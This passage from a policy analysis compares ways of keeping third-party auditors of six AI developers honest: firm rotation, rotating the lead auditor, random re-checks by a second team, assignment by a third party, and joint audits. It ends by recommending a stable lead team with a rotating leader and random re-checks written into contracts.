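| Have a second team re-check a random sample | Large gain if the team tests the system itself† | Large gain, because auditors can expect someone to expose false findings† | Moderate, depending on the sample | A second team needs access, but only to the sampled work |
| Have a third party assign the auditor | Little gain unless the fee also pays for deeper tests† | Large gain† | Moderate: the audit plus administration | Manageable if the third party vets the firms |
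| Use two auditors at once | Gain only if they test the same claims independently† | Some gain, because the developer must persuade both† | About double | Two full teams have access all the time |

**Firm rotation** suits this market badly. With four qualified firms, a developer that had to replace its auditor would have three others to choose from. If one had helped design the developer's safeguards and a competitor partly owned another, only one would remain. The departing firm would also have to look for its next client among the other five developers, who may have heard how strict it was. Rotation could therefore make an auditor more dependent on the goodwill of developers in general, although its purpose in accounting is to make an auditor less dependent on its client.

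**Rotating the lead individual** avoids most of these problems. The team keeps its knowledge of the systems, and the developer has only one new person to vet. The Chinese and American studies of audit partners differ on how much this helps. The firm also still wants to keep the client. Rotating the leader may be worth doing because it causes little disruption, especially if the new leader has not spent a year shadowing the old one.

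**Re-checking a sample** looks more promising, because it can improve both discovery and reporting. If the six audits cost $1 million each, repeating a fifth of the work would add about $1.2 million a year, plus the time the second team needs to learn the systems. Hiring a second auditor for every developer would add $6 million.

The sample should include some results from every audit. If the second team instead re-checked one randomly chosen developer's whole audit each year, any given developer would have a 58% chance of going three years without a re-check (5/6 × 5/6 × 5/6), and an auditor might well risk being re-checked at those odds.

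Kalkar and colleagues would reserve part of their fund for repeat evaluations, which neither the companies that paid nor the original evaluators could block. They also propose inspections of randomly chosen engagements, modelled on the PCAOB's. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an oversight body could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access.

**Assignment by a third party** most directly addresses an auditor's fear of losing a client. The Gujarat experiment supports it, although it tested random assignment, central payment and back-checks together. Assignment would be less random in AI, since perhaps only two of the four firms could competently audit a given developer. It would also probably require a law, because developers could otherwise reject any auditor they dislike by refusing access.

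**Two auditors at once** would help only if both examined the same claims, as with joint audits of companies. As long as experts are scarce, developers may instead divide the work by expertise, with one organisation testing for biological risks and the other for hacking.

The best fit for this market is probably one lead team that stays for several years but changes its leader from time to time, with a separate team re-checking part of its work. Developers could start the re-checks without waiting for a law. In the contracts they are due to sign by December 31, the six companies could give a second team the right to choose a few results at random and repeat the tests without notice.
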